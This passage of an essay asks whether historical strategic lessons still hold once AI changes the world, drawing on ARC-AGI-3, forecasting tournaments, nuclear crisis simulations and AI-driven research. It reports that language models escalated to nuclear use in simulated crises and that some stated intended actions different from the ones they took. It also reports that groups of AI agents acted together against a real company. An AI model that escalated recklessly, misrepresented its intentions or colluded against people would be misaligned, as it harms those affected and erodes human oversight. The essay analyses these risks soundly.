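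Opening moves, the most specific knowledge that chess players have, carried over less well to new rules. The Chigorin Defence is slightly inferior but playable in ordinary chess. When pawns could move sideways, AlphaZero beat it in every game of a small sample, without relying on any short trick that a careful player might spot in advance. Four first moves that made up 13% of AlphaZero's preferences in ordinary chess made up 60% when pawns could advance only one square at a time.

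Unlike strategists, AlphaZero could play the equivalent of decades of human chess in a day, and it had the exact new rules from the first move. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal knowledge also assumes that the agent is told what has changed. An army in a new kind of war has to discover the rules while fighting.

### Working out the rules during the test

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released a test in which AI systems play small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The system can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win.

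The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The games used for scoring are private, and the designers deliberately made them different from the public examples.

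A system's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a typical successful human, and later levels count for more. If the human needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 50, it scores 4%, and the testers stop it after 50 actions.

The best model when ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Each completed level earns at least about 4% of its maximum score, so the model completed at most about an eighth of the levels, after weighting. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the Standard one gives every company's models the same minimal set-up. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In that set-up,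 on its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

GPT-6 Astra learned each game without retraining. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its input text keeps growing. For example, the model might press a key, see a block slide left and write "key 2 moves the block left" in its notes. That note is part of the input on the next turn and influences the next move. If the block later slides right, the model can correct the note. A model that keeps notes may need only a few key presses to learn a new rule, whereas OpenAI Five needed huge numbers of practice games to absorb one into its weights.

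ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes were unusually compact. The model invented a shorthand to record where objects were, which screen positions operated which mechanisms, and the sequence of moves still to make. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. Checking predictions this way would be valuable in strategy, because it shows when a lesson no longer holds.

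Memory greatly affected the model's score. On its "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's earlier reasoning available from one turn to the next and compress it when the record gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings switched on, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. Some of the models' apparent inability to adapt therefore came from forgetting what they had just worked out. What a model learns this way is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves the notes.

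Preparation for particular games transferred poorly. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With one harness, which had a strategy built in by hand, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

A subtler kind of preparation is harder to rule out. AI companies can generate many lookalike puzzles and train on them, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier tests in the series. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the right colour codes for one of those tests without being told them. If a company had done the same with lookalike games, its model would be applying familiar patterns to new cases, which is easier than learning something new. A high score alone doesn't show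 which of these the model did. But the private games are varied enough that a jump from 0.50% to 62.7% in half a year is hard to dismiss, so older claims that language models can't handle unfamiliar situations are out of date.

The games still differ greatly from strategy. ARC Prize itself says that they have fixed, closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A player sees the effect of each action immediately, the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and no human opponent studies the player's habits. The later levels also combine lessons from the earlier ones, so an early lesson stays true. A better test of how long lessons last would reverse a rule halfway through, without warning, and count how many actions the model wasted before it adjusted.

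### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments test predictions about the real world, where the rules aren't fixed. The fairest ones use only questions that nobody can answer yet. The forecasting website Metaculus runs such tournaments, in which automated forecasters ("bots") built around language models compete with each other and with experienced human professionals.

In the January to April 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions that would be settled by May, and the professional forecasters won again. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven such analyses, reports that the professionals led by a large margin in each of the first four quarterly comparisons, although the bots kept improving.

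Some developers have claimed that their systems already match the best human forecasters. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, most of these claims rest on backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, and live tests with many questions have not reliably confirmed them. Backtests are prone to leaks because a model may recall the outcome or, if it searches the web, find a page updated after the event.

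The gap between AI systems and professional forecasters may be closing. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the best AI systems at about 31 points by July 2026, against 36 for top professionals, and projects that they will draw level about six months later. The estimate assumes that the extra software around a good bot is worth nine months of progress in the underlying model. Several people in the field told the blogger that nine months was too low, and a few leading human forecasters were no longer confident of winning. However, the estimate extrapolates a trend, and live results up to May still favoured the professionals.

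Experienced forecasters can miss a change in the world, as they did on a Metaculus question about whether youth unemployment in China would be above 18% in August 2024. Metaculus reports that the professionals gave this a 6% chance and the bots 62%, and it happened. The professionals had expected unemployment to fall after July, as it usually did, while the bots gave more weight to a sharp rise in July and predicted that it would persist. This is the same choice as the one between a long and a short window of past cases, and here the short window gave the better forecast.

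The professionals had reason to distrust the old seasonal pattern because China had changed how it calculated the figure a few months earlier, leaving out students, and the new series did not yet include an August. Many students graduate and start looking for work in summer, so the pattern in the old figures was not a safe guide to the new ones. But this question can't show that bots are generally better at noticing such changes, because Metaculus lists it among their biggest wins. Always following the latest figure would fail whenever a spike was a one-off.

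Although there are 297 questions, they are also weak evidence about structural breaks because they all cover the same few months. A break in world politics during that time would have affected many of them together, but none occurred, so none of the questions tested how the bots handle one. If such a break comes once every 30 years, a four-month tournament has about a 1% chance of including one, and even a year and a half of tournaments has only about a 5% chance. The scores can therefore show how well the bots forecast when the world is changing at its normal pace, but hardly anything about how they would do after a shock.

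We would also like to know how quickly a model's forecasts get worse with time after its training cutoff. Suppose a model whose data end in January scores 20 points on questions from February and 12 on questions from December. The model may have gone out of date, or the December questions may have been harder. Testing a second model, identical except for a later cutoff, could show which. If it scored 20 on the December questions, the first model's older training data would explain the 8-point difference between them.

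News searches make a bot's training cutoff matter less, because the bot can read about later events. In the 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* says the differences between their scores could be due to chance. The choice of language model mattered more. Newer models usually have later cutoffs as well as better reasoning, so part of their advantage could come from fresher knowledge, but the tournament can't separate the two effects.

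A model can learn from an internet search that a new weapon exists, but it won't find evidence of how the weapon changes the odds until people have used it. In the meantime, the model has to rely on what it learned about the world before the weapon existed, or reason its way to an answer.

### What a model with an old cutoff could show

Researchers could test how well a language model reasons across a structural break by training it only on text from before a past break, without waiting for the next one. Text written before the end of July 1945, for example, would cover strategic bombing, sea power and the failure of appeasement, but not nuclear deterrence. The researchers would then describe the atomic bomb's power and cost to the model and ask it what armed forces should do.

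Brodie worked from much the same historical record, so the model's answer can be compared with his. His deductions held up better than his technical forecasts. If the model recommended more fighter planes and forward bases, the record would have misled it. If it concluded that retaliation now mattered more than defence, that would be good evidence that a reader of old cases can sometimes reason correctly about a world that has changed.

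Such a test would be easy to spoil. Digital copies of old books often contain modern introductions, and a few misdated documents could reveal the answer. Researchers who know how history turned out might also ask leading questions, such as ones that mention retaliation. They could check for both problems by also describing an invented weapon, such as a bomb with the same power that cost a thousand times as much. Brodie's argument depended on bombs being cheap enough to build in thousands, so a model reasoning from the description should give a different answer for the expensive bomb, while a model repeating leaked text about deterrence probably wouldn't.

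A model trained only on older text would also have far less to learn from than current models do, so it might fail because it was weak and not because its lessons were outdated. Researchers could check by asking it about matters in 1946 that the atomic bomb barely affected. If it did well on those and badly on military questions, outdated lessons would be the likelier explanation. But there are only a few historical breaks as large as the one in 1945 to test, and success on one would not guarantee success on the next.

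### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Simulated crises come closest to strategy in their subject matter. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely resembling those of the Cold War. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves.

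On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. The opponent chose at the same time. The options came from a shortened version of the "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965, and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

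The models' reasoning was full of Cold War ideas. They wrote about rungs on the ladder and "escalation dominance", Kahn's term for being able to threaten a step that the other side can't match. Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool, echoing Schelling's suggestion that a reputation for irrationality could be useful. All three models treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as different in kind from the steps below it.

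Payne thinks the models drew this logic from the situation, because nobody had instructed them in Kahn's theory in any detail. Memory seems at least as good an explanation, since Kahn and Schelling are among the most discussed writers on nuclear strategy and their ideas almost certainly appear in the models' training data. The prompts also used phrases such as "escalation control" and "action rung", which would point a model trained on that writing towards Kahn. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. This matters because a model that repeats its training data may be less likely to recognize when Cold War logic no longer applies than one that reasons from the situation.

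The models also did not show the restraint of real leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The officials who played Schelling's Berlin games, by contrast, were very reluctant to escalate. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who also found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

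One reason may be that the written record contains more argument about nuclear threats than evidence of the fear leaders felt when they faced one. Another is that a model may behave as if it is playing a game it should win. People who play war games also know they are in a game, but they would have to live through a real war. We can't tell from these games what a model would recommend to a government in an actual crisis.

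The models' forecasts of each other's behavior provide the most useful result on how long lessons last. In games without a deadline, the models predicted each other fairly well, largely from reputation. GPT-5.2 was known for restraint and lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight because it escalated sharply when it was about to lose.

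GPT-5.2's opponents often failed to predict its late escalation. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted on the last turn that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger actions than it took, and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out war.

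GPT-5.2's opponents had learned that it held back, but this was true only as long as it had time to recover, as it had on every earlier turn. Both players could read the deadline in the scenario. Claude even wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's restraint, yet it did not change its forecast enough. The simulation's design may have made the mistake more likely, because it gave most weight to an opponent's recent moves, and GPT-5.2's had been restrained.

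The sample is small, and if deadlines had made no difference, there was about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games. Each deadline also belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other details. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which are much better at learning an unfamiliar game, might also be better at learning an opponent's limits.

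The models got feedback after every turn, far more often than real governments do in a crisis. The rules stayed the same throughout, but one player's behaviour changed suddenly. Payne has published his code, so other researchers could change the rules too. They could announce halfway through a game that one side now had a defence that stopped every missile. The other side could then no longer retaliate, and most of what Kahn and Schelling wrote about mutual deterrence would stop applying. If the models kept quoting it, that would be strong evidence that they were repeating Cold War lessons without checking whether the conditions still held.

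## How AI may change who competes, how fast and by what means

AI may cause the next break in strategic history. It could bring new kinds of actors into conflicts, speed up decisions, expose weapons that states now hide, and shorten the time between major changes. Most of this is still prediction. Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge warned in 2019 against deducing strategic effects from technology alone, because new technologies often do less than people expect and their effects depend on conditions or offset one another. The table therefore separates observed effects from predicted ones.

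| Change | Older lesson at stake | Observed | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines make decisions | Leaders' fear of war limits escalation | Language models escalate readily in simulated crises | Governments let AI systems choose their responses |
| Decisions speed up | Time to think makes crises safer | Nuclear powers are adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure | Events move too fast for people to review |
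| Actors can be copied | A large population is an advantage | One person directs nine AI research agents | Organisations have 10,000 AI workers per person |
| Detection improves | Hidden nuclear forces survive a first strike | Warheads can destroy most silos; software searches images for launchers | One state can track all of another's submarines and launchers |
| AI does research | Armies have years to absorb each major change | AI speeds up parts of AI research | A century of technological progress takes a decade |

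### Decisions without fear, fatigue or careers

Much of what strategists know about crises comes from how frightened people behaved in them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a "balance of nerves" decides disputes between nuclear powers more than the balance of power does. He traces this view to theorists such as Schelling.

Suppose a government's interests justify standing firm in a crisis until the risk of war reaches 5%, but its frightened leaders would give way at 1%. An AI system with the same aims and no fear would hold out until 5%. The risk of war could then be five times as high even though neither side's aims had changed, and the record of past crises would understate that risk.

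Fear also causes mistakes. In 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had begun, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, had to persuade him not to launch a nuclear torpedo. A machine would not have been exhausted or angry, though it might have misread the same evidence. Designers could also make a system cautious, for example by having it treat any nuclear use as far worse than losing a dispute. A system without fear therefore need not be reckless, but its restraint depends on its design and training, and we can learn little about either from how past leaders behaved.

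Nonviolent campaigns have often won when soldiers or police refused to act against them. Some soldiers and police refuse because they have relatives in the crowd or worry about keeping their jobs under the next government. Neither reason would apply to an automated security force. If a ruler could rely on such a force, opponents could no longer bring that ruler down by winning over the security services. This is still a projection, since no ruler is known to have such a force.

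The evidence on crises comes mostly from simulations such as Payne's, in which language models used nuclear weapons far more readily than real leaders have. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical of this research. It describes a King's College study, presumably Payne's, as one of scores of similar projects, and compares the fear behind them to a familiar theme in films. The objection in its title is reasonable as long as people make the final decision, but governments have considered giving that up before. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, the Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically after an attack that appeared to have destroyed the country's leadership.

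### Decisions too fast for people to review

Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, thought that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "filled with far more risks". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use his remark in a thought experiment in which history runs ten times as fast, so the crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

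Crises could speed up if each side used AI to detect threats and plan responses. A government that waited for its officials to check every recommendation might fear falling behind one that didn't. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out more creative ones. Commanders may also trust the machine over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias.

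A very accurate warning system can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being genuine. An officer with an hour to decide can look for other evidence, but one with two minutes may rely only on the system's record of being right on thousands of days in a row.

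AI already makes some battlefield decisions without human review. In Ukraine, for example, some drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres. The change is less clear in nuclear forces. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025) reports that the United States is already integrating AI into its nuclear weapons systems, and the Irregular Warfare Center says that three nuclear powers are doing so quickly without having agreed what human control means in practice. Neither report shows that an AI system can order a launch.

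Leaders have also faced short deadlines for decades, because a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. States have reduced the pressure by making sure they can retaliate later. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the country, so Britain does not have to respond within minutes. Speed is most dangerous for a government that expects to lose its weapons, or its means of ordering their use, if it waits.

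AI could create that expectation by making cyber attacks on nuclear command networks more effective. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten those networks, and also the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. An attacker also can't test its malicious software on the real network without seeming to start a war. But a government that merely fears such an attack may let lower-ranking officers order a launch, which makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

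### Actors that can be copied

A state needs about twenty years to raise and educate an engineer, so a large population has been a lasting advantage in war and industry. A developer can copy a trained AI system as easily as any other large file, but the number of copies that can run at once depends on chips and electricity.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes an experiment at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, in which one person set the initial research directions and nine AI agents carried out the research. Clark says the company now feels more like one of 40,000 people than 4,000, but this is an impression from someone with a stake in the product. His forecast that some organisations will have 10,000 AI workers for every human goes far beyond the experiment. The agents will not always work as their owners intend. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,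 reported that groups of AI agents had acted together against a real company the month before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the number of AI workers to grow very quickly. In their example, AI research effort starts out equal to that of 100,000 expert human researchers. If it then grew fivefold a year, which is their conservative estimate, it would match that of today's roughly ten million working researchers in less than three years. A human workforce growing by 4% a year would need about 117 years to grow as much.

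Adding copies of an AI system may help less than adding people, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose nine analysts each have a 20% chance of misjudging an enemy's intentions. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If nine copies of one system have the same error rate but always err together, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will make the error harder to notice. An enemy who finds a way to deceive one copy may also be able to deceive all of them.

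People still have to check what AI systems produce. Clark says staff at Anthropic increasingly do this, and people often slow the systems down. If one person can supervise 20 agents, 10,000 agents need 500 supervisors, so skilled people remain scarce even if they need fewer colleagues. The number of supervisors would matter less if AI systems could reliably check each other, but copies with the same blind spots are likely to miss the same errors.

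Population also matters for physical tasks. In Ukraine, closing gaps in the front line takes infantry. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still lost both wars. Copied AI workers would first make research, planning and cyber operations depend less on population. They would have less effect on a state's ability to hold a town unless robots improve a great deal. They also create a new weakness, because a rival might be able to steal a trained model.

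### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

States protect their nuclear weapons from a first strike by putting missiles in hardened silos, hiding them on submarines or trucks, and building large numbers of them. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is undermining both hardening and hiding. Their International Security policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, says that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

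If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, an average of about 166 silos would survive using the 1985 figure, and two using the 2017 figure. With the 2017 figure, a third warhead per silo would give the attacker about an 82% chance of destroying all 200, assuming each warhead succeeds or fails independently. Better guidance and navigation caused most of this change, so silos would be vulnerable even if AI made no further progress.

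AI could make more difference to weapons that move. The American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. By 2016, according to Defense One's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers*, US intelligence agencies had a $10 million project to train computers to pick out launcher-shaped objects in satellite and drone images. In unclassified models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so software that narrows down the area reduces the number of warheads needed.

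Submarines are much harder to find. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI, and they gave their reasons to 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. But a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine at once.

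If a state has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has a 95% chance of locating each one, the enemy has only a 60% chance of locating all ten. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.9% chance of locating each one. The calculation assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, which may make submarines look safer than they are, because a new method that reveals one submarine may well reveal every other submarine of the same design.

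The lesson that submarines can hide has also never held for every navy. Lieber and Press say that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Winter-Levy agrees that the Americans were good at this, because Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but he says the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for doubting that American submarines would survive. Lieber and Press's case is therefore strongest for countries with smaller or less advanced nuclear forces, and they say in their brief that those countries will struggle most.

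Hiders can also respond, often cheaply, by covering roads with netting, building decoy launchers, or playing recordings of submarine sounds underwater. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist argues that AI may help with deception so much that it becomes a "fog of war machine". Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

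In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could overcome these obstacles. He expects the attacker to miss some weapons but stop them after launch with missile defences. Current defences could not do this. According to his *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would stop about 96% of those targeted, the same share of V-1s that London's defenders stopped on their best day, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads. Pimpale expects AI to cut costs enough for a superpower to afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

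He also points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attacker might not need to hunt for them. This is a serious objection to relying on mobility, and it doesn't depend on future technology. But rivals would be able to see 100,000 interceptors being built, and sending launchers out onto the roads takes far less time than building that many. Rivals could also turn to weapons that avoid missile defences, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon.

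A sudden improvement in software would give rivals less warning. If a state became much better at analysing images it already collected, its rivals might not notice and so take no precautions. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI progress gives one state an advantage faster than others can adapt. He accepts that very rapid progress could create periods of dangerous vulnerability, although governments would still need time to test a new system and trust it.

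Deterrence could weaken before anyone can reliably find submarines. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a state could become less confident that it can retaliate if an enemy can locate its submarines. The Institute for Law & AI expects states to take big risks to preserve their nuclear deterrent if they believe advanced AI endangers it. They might build more warheads or drive their launchers faster, and either could lead to accidents or an arms race even if their fears were mistaken.

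Brodie's deductions about the atomic bomb allowed a large margin for error, but a disarming strike allows almost none. The technology for finding 95% of an enemy's weapons may be nearly the same as the technology for finding all of them, but an attacker who destroys only 95% could still lose several cities. Nobody can test such an attack in advance, and an estimate of what sensors can do doesn't show whether a president would trust them. Sechser, Narang and Talmadge's warning is particularly relevant here.

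### Shorter intervals between changes

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, they will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If they are right, lessons that depend on technology could go out of date much sooner.

Their estimate allows for diminishing returns, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and often duplicate each other's work. They assume that technology now improves by about 1.25% a year while research effort grows by 4% a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump to about 21 times its current level and then grow by 40% a year, reaching about 620 times today's level after ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. They accept that slow experiments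 and equipment shortages would slow progress, but think AI research effort would exceed the requirement by enough to still produce a century of progress in a decade.

Suppose wars kept coming at the same rate while their conditions changed ten times as fast. Starting from the slower drift in the earlier example, the army would do best to look back 17 episodes instead of 79, and its typical error would roughly double. This assumes that success rates drift in step with technology. Lessons about political aims, such as Russia's in Ukraine, might hardly be affected.

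If AI sped up technological change, people would not think any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the technological changes of 1925–2025 while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Staff colleges might have to rewrite a course before their students had finished it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether AI research has begun to speed itself up. Better AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which make the next AI better. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. In their model, this happens when

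return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

They set the first term at about 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

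The best available estimate is that each extra point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is the 9% gain compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

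However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent acceleration. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 2% each, the last eight would have had to add about 17% each, above the threshold, to reach a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

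These findings are more relevant to MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, in which AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. They do not refute the main claim, because the conservative scenario has no self-sustaining loop. It relies on AI matching human researchers and on computing power and algorithms continuing to improve afterwards. But Cunningham and colleagues also point out that finding better algorithms may require ever more computing power, and the money or electricity for it could run out. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

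Progress could also speed up in some fields and not others. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to start in work that computers can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. Methods of cyber attack might then change every few weeks while ships still took years to build and treaties years to negotiate. A general could reasonably rely on an old lesson about supplying an army overseas but would need to check whether last month's advice on protecting the army's computers still held.

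## Whether a world transformed by AI has any historical reference class

If AI only made familiar things happen faster, strategists could go on using the historical record and rely less on its older parts. A stronger claim is that advanced AI would put the world outside the record altogether. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human beings made the decisions in every recorded strategic episode.
2. The results depended on that.
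3. Advanced AI will take those decisions out of human hands.
4. So the record can't supply the odds of what happens next, however many episodes it contains.

Learning theory gives the last step some support, because studying more cases from before a break doesn't help us learn the break's effects. The conclusion therefore depends largely on whether the premises are true.

### Testing the premises

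The first premise holds for wars, crises and coups, apart from a few recent incidents such as the attack on a company by groups of AI agents in July 2026. It doesn't hold if the record includes evolution. The historian Ian Morris, interviewed in *Whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, thinks biological brains are the only comparison we have for machine intelligence, though an imperfect one. He points out that more intelligent species repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones during human evolution, and he doubts that Neanderthals could conceive of the threat from *Homo sapiens*. But Neanderthals did not design, train and test *Homo sapiens* before having to compete with them, as humans can with AI.

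The historical record can't settle the second premise. People made the decisions in every war in the datasets, so no statistical method can separate their contribution from that of other factors. Other evidence suggests that the premise is true of some lessons and false of others. Leaders' fear may have helped to end nuclear crises peacefully, and language models have escalated readily in simulated crises. But a tank without fuel stops, and an invasion of Taiwan has to cross the same strait, whether a person or an AI is in command.

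The third premise is partly a matter of degree, because AI is unlikely to take over every decision at once. Suppose people handle 90% of future crises and AI systems handle the rest. If 2% of the crises that people handle end in war, the overall rate must lie between 1.8% (if no AI-handled crises end in war) and 11.8% (if all of them do). If AI systems handle half of all crises, the range widens to between 1% and 51%. The historical record therefore becomes less useful gradually, provided that AI doesn't also change the outcomes of the crises that people still handle.

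*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends a similar pair of numbers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In CSET's example, one side of a six-sided die is known to have a star and three others might have one. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, the lowest probability consistent with the evidence, and the "plausibility" is 4/6, the highest. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes much more from ignorance than from randomness, so ordinary probabilities are not always the best way to express it.

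### Why the data don't choose the class

A stand-off between the United States and China over a powerful AI system would be at once a dispute between nuclear powers, a dispute between major trading partners and a race for a new technology. Each of these classes could give a different chance of war. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek examines the general problem that an event's probability can change with how we classify it. The data don't show which class is right. Choosing the narrowest doesn't help, because with enough detail the class contains only the event itself, which hasn't happened yet.

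Philosophers usually regard the reference class problem as one for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens within a class. Hájek argues that the main alternatives, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, have their own versions of it. A forecaster who calls 20% a personal judgement still has to decide which cases to treat as similar.

Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check its predictions separately for young drivers, city drivers and young city drivers, and correct them wherever they are off. Advanced AI will arrive only once, so forecasters can't check their choice of class in this way.

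### Five candidates

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for treating AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. They say that even powerful methods spread slowly because organisations have to change before they can use them. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. If AI is similar, armies and governments will have decades to adapt, and the history of earlier technologies will help them.

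But this class leaves out the largest technological changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish technologies such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy, from nuclear weapons, which transformed war and diplomacy but had few other uses. They rank the agricultural and industrial revolutions above both. When they plotted the world's average output and capacity for war from 2000 BCE onwards, both lines turned sharply upwards around the industrial revolution, and no other technological change had so broad an effect. Comparing AI only with electricity assumes that AI won't change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

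In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson compares a transformation by AI with the arrival of farming and industry. He argues that each of these switched the economy to a much faster rate of growth, while fire, writing and computers did not. Each switch took much less time than the economy had been taking to double. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so another switch on the same pattern would take far less than 23 years.

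The reference class of past transitions has very few members, and the pattern in them depends on how one measures it. Hanson has counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. By these dates, each era before industry was 200 to 300 times shorter than the one before it. If that pattern had held, the industrial era would have lasted only 30 to 50 years and ended in the nineteenth century. Hanson uses growth rates instead of dates, and in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) he expected the next transition in about 2150. Four cases are too few to show which method is better. A commenter on the blog post *The Weak Inside View* also noted that one could add more transitions, such as the evolution of multicellular life.

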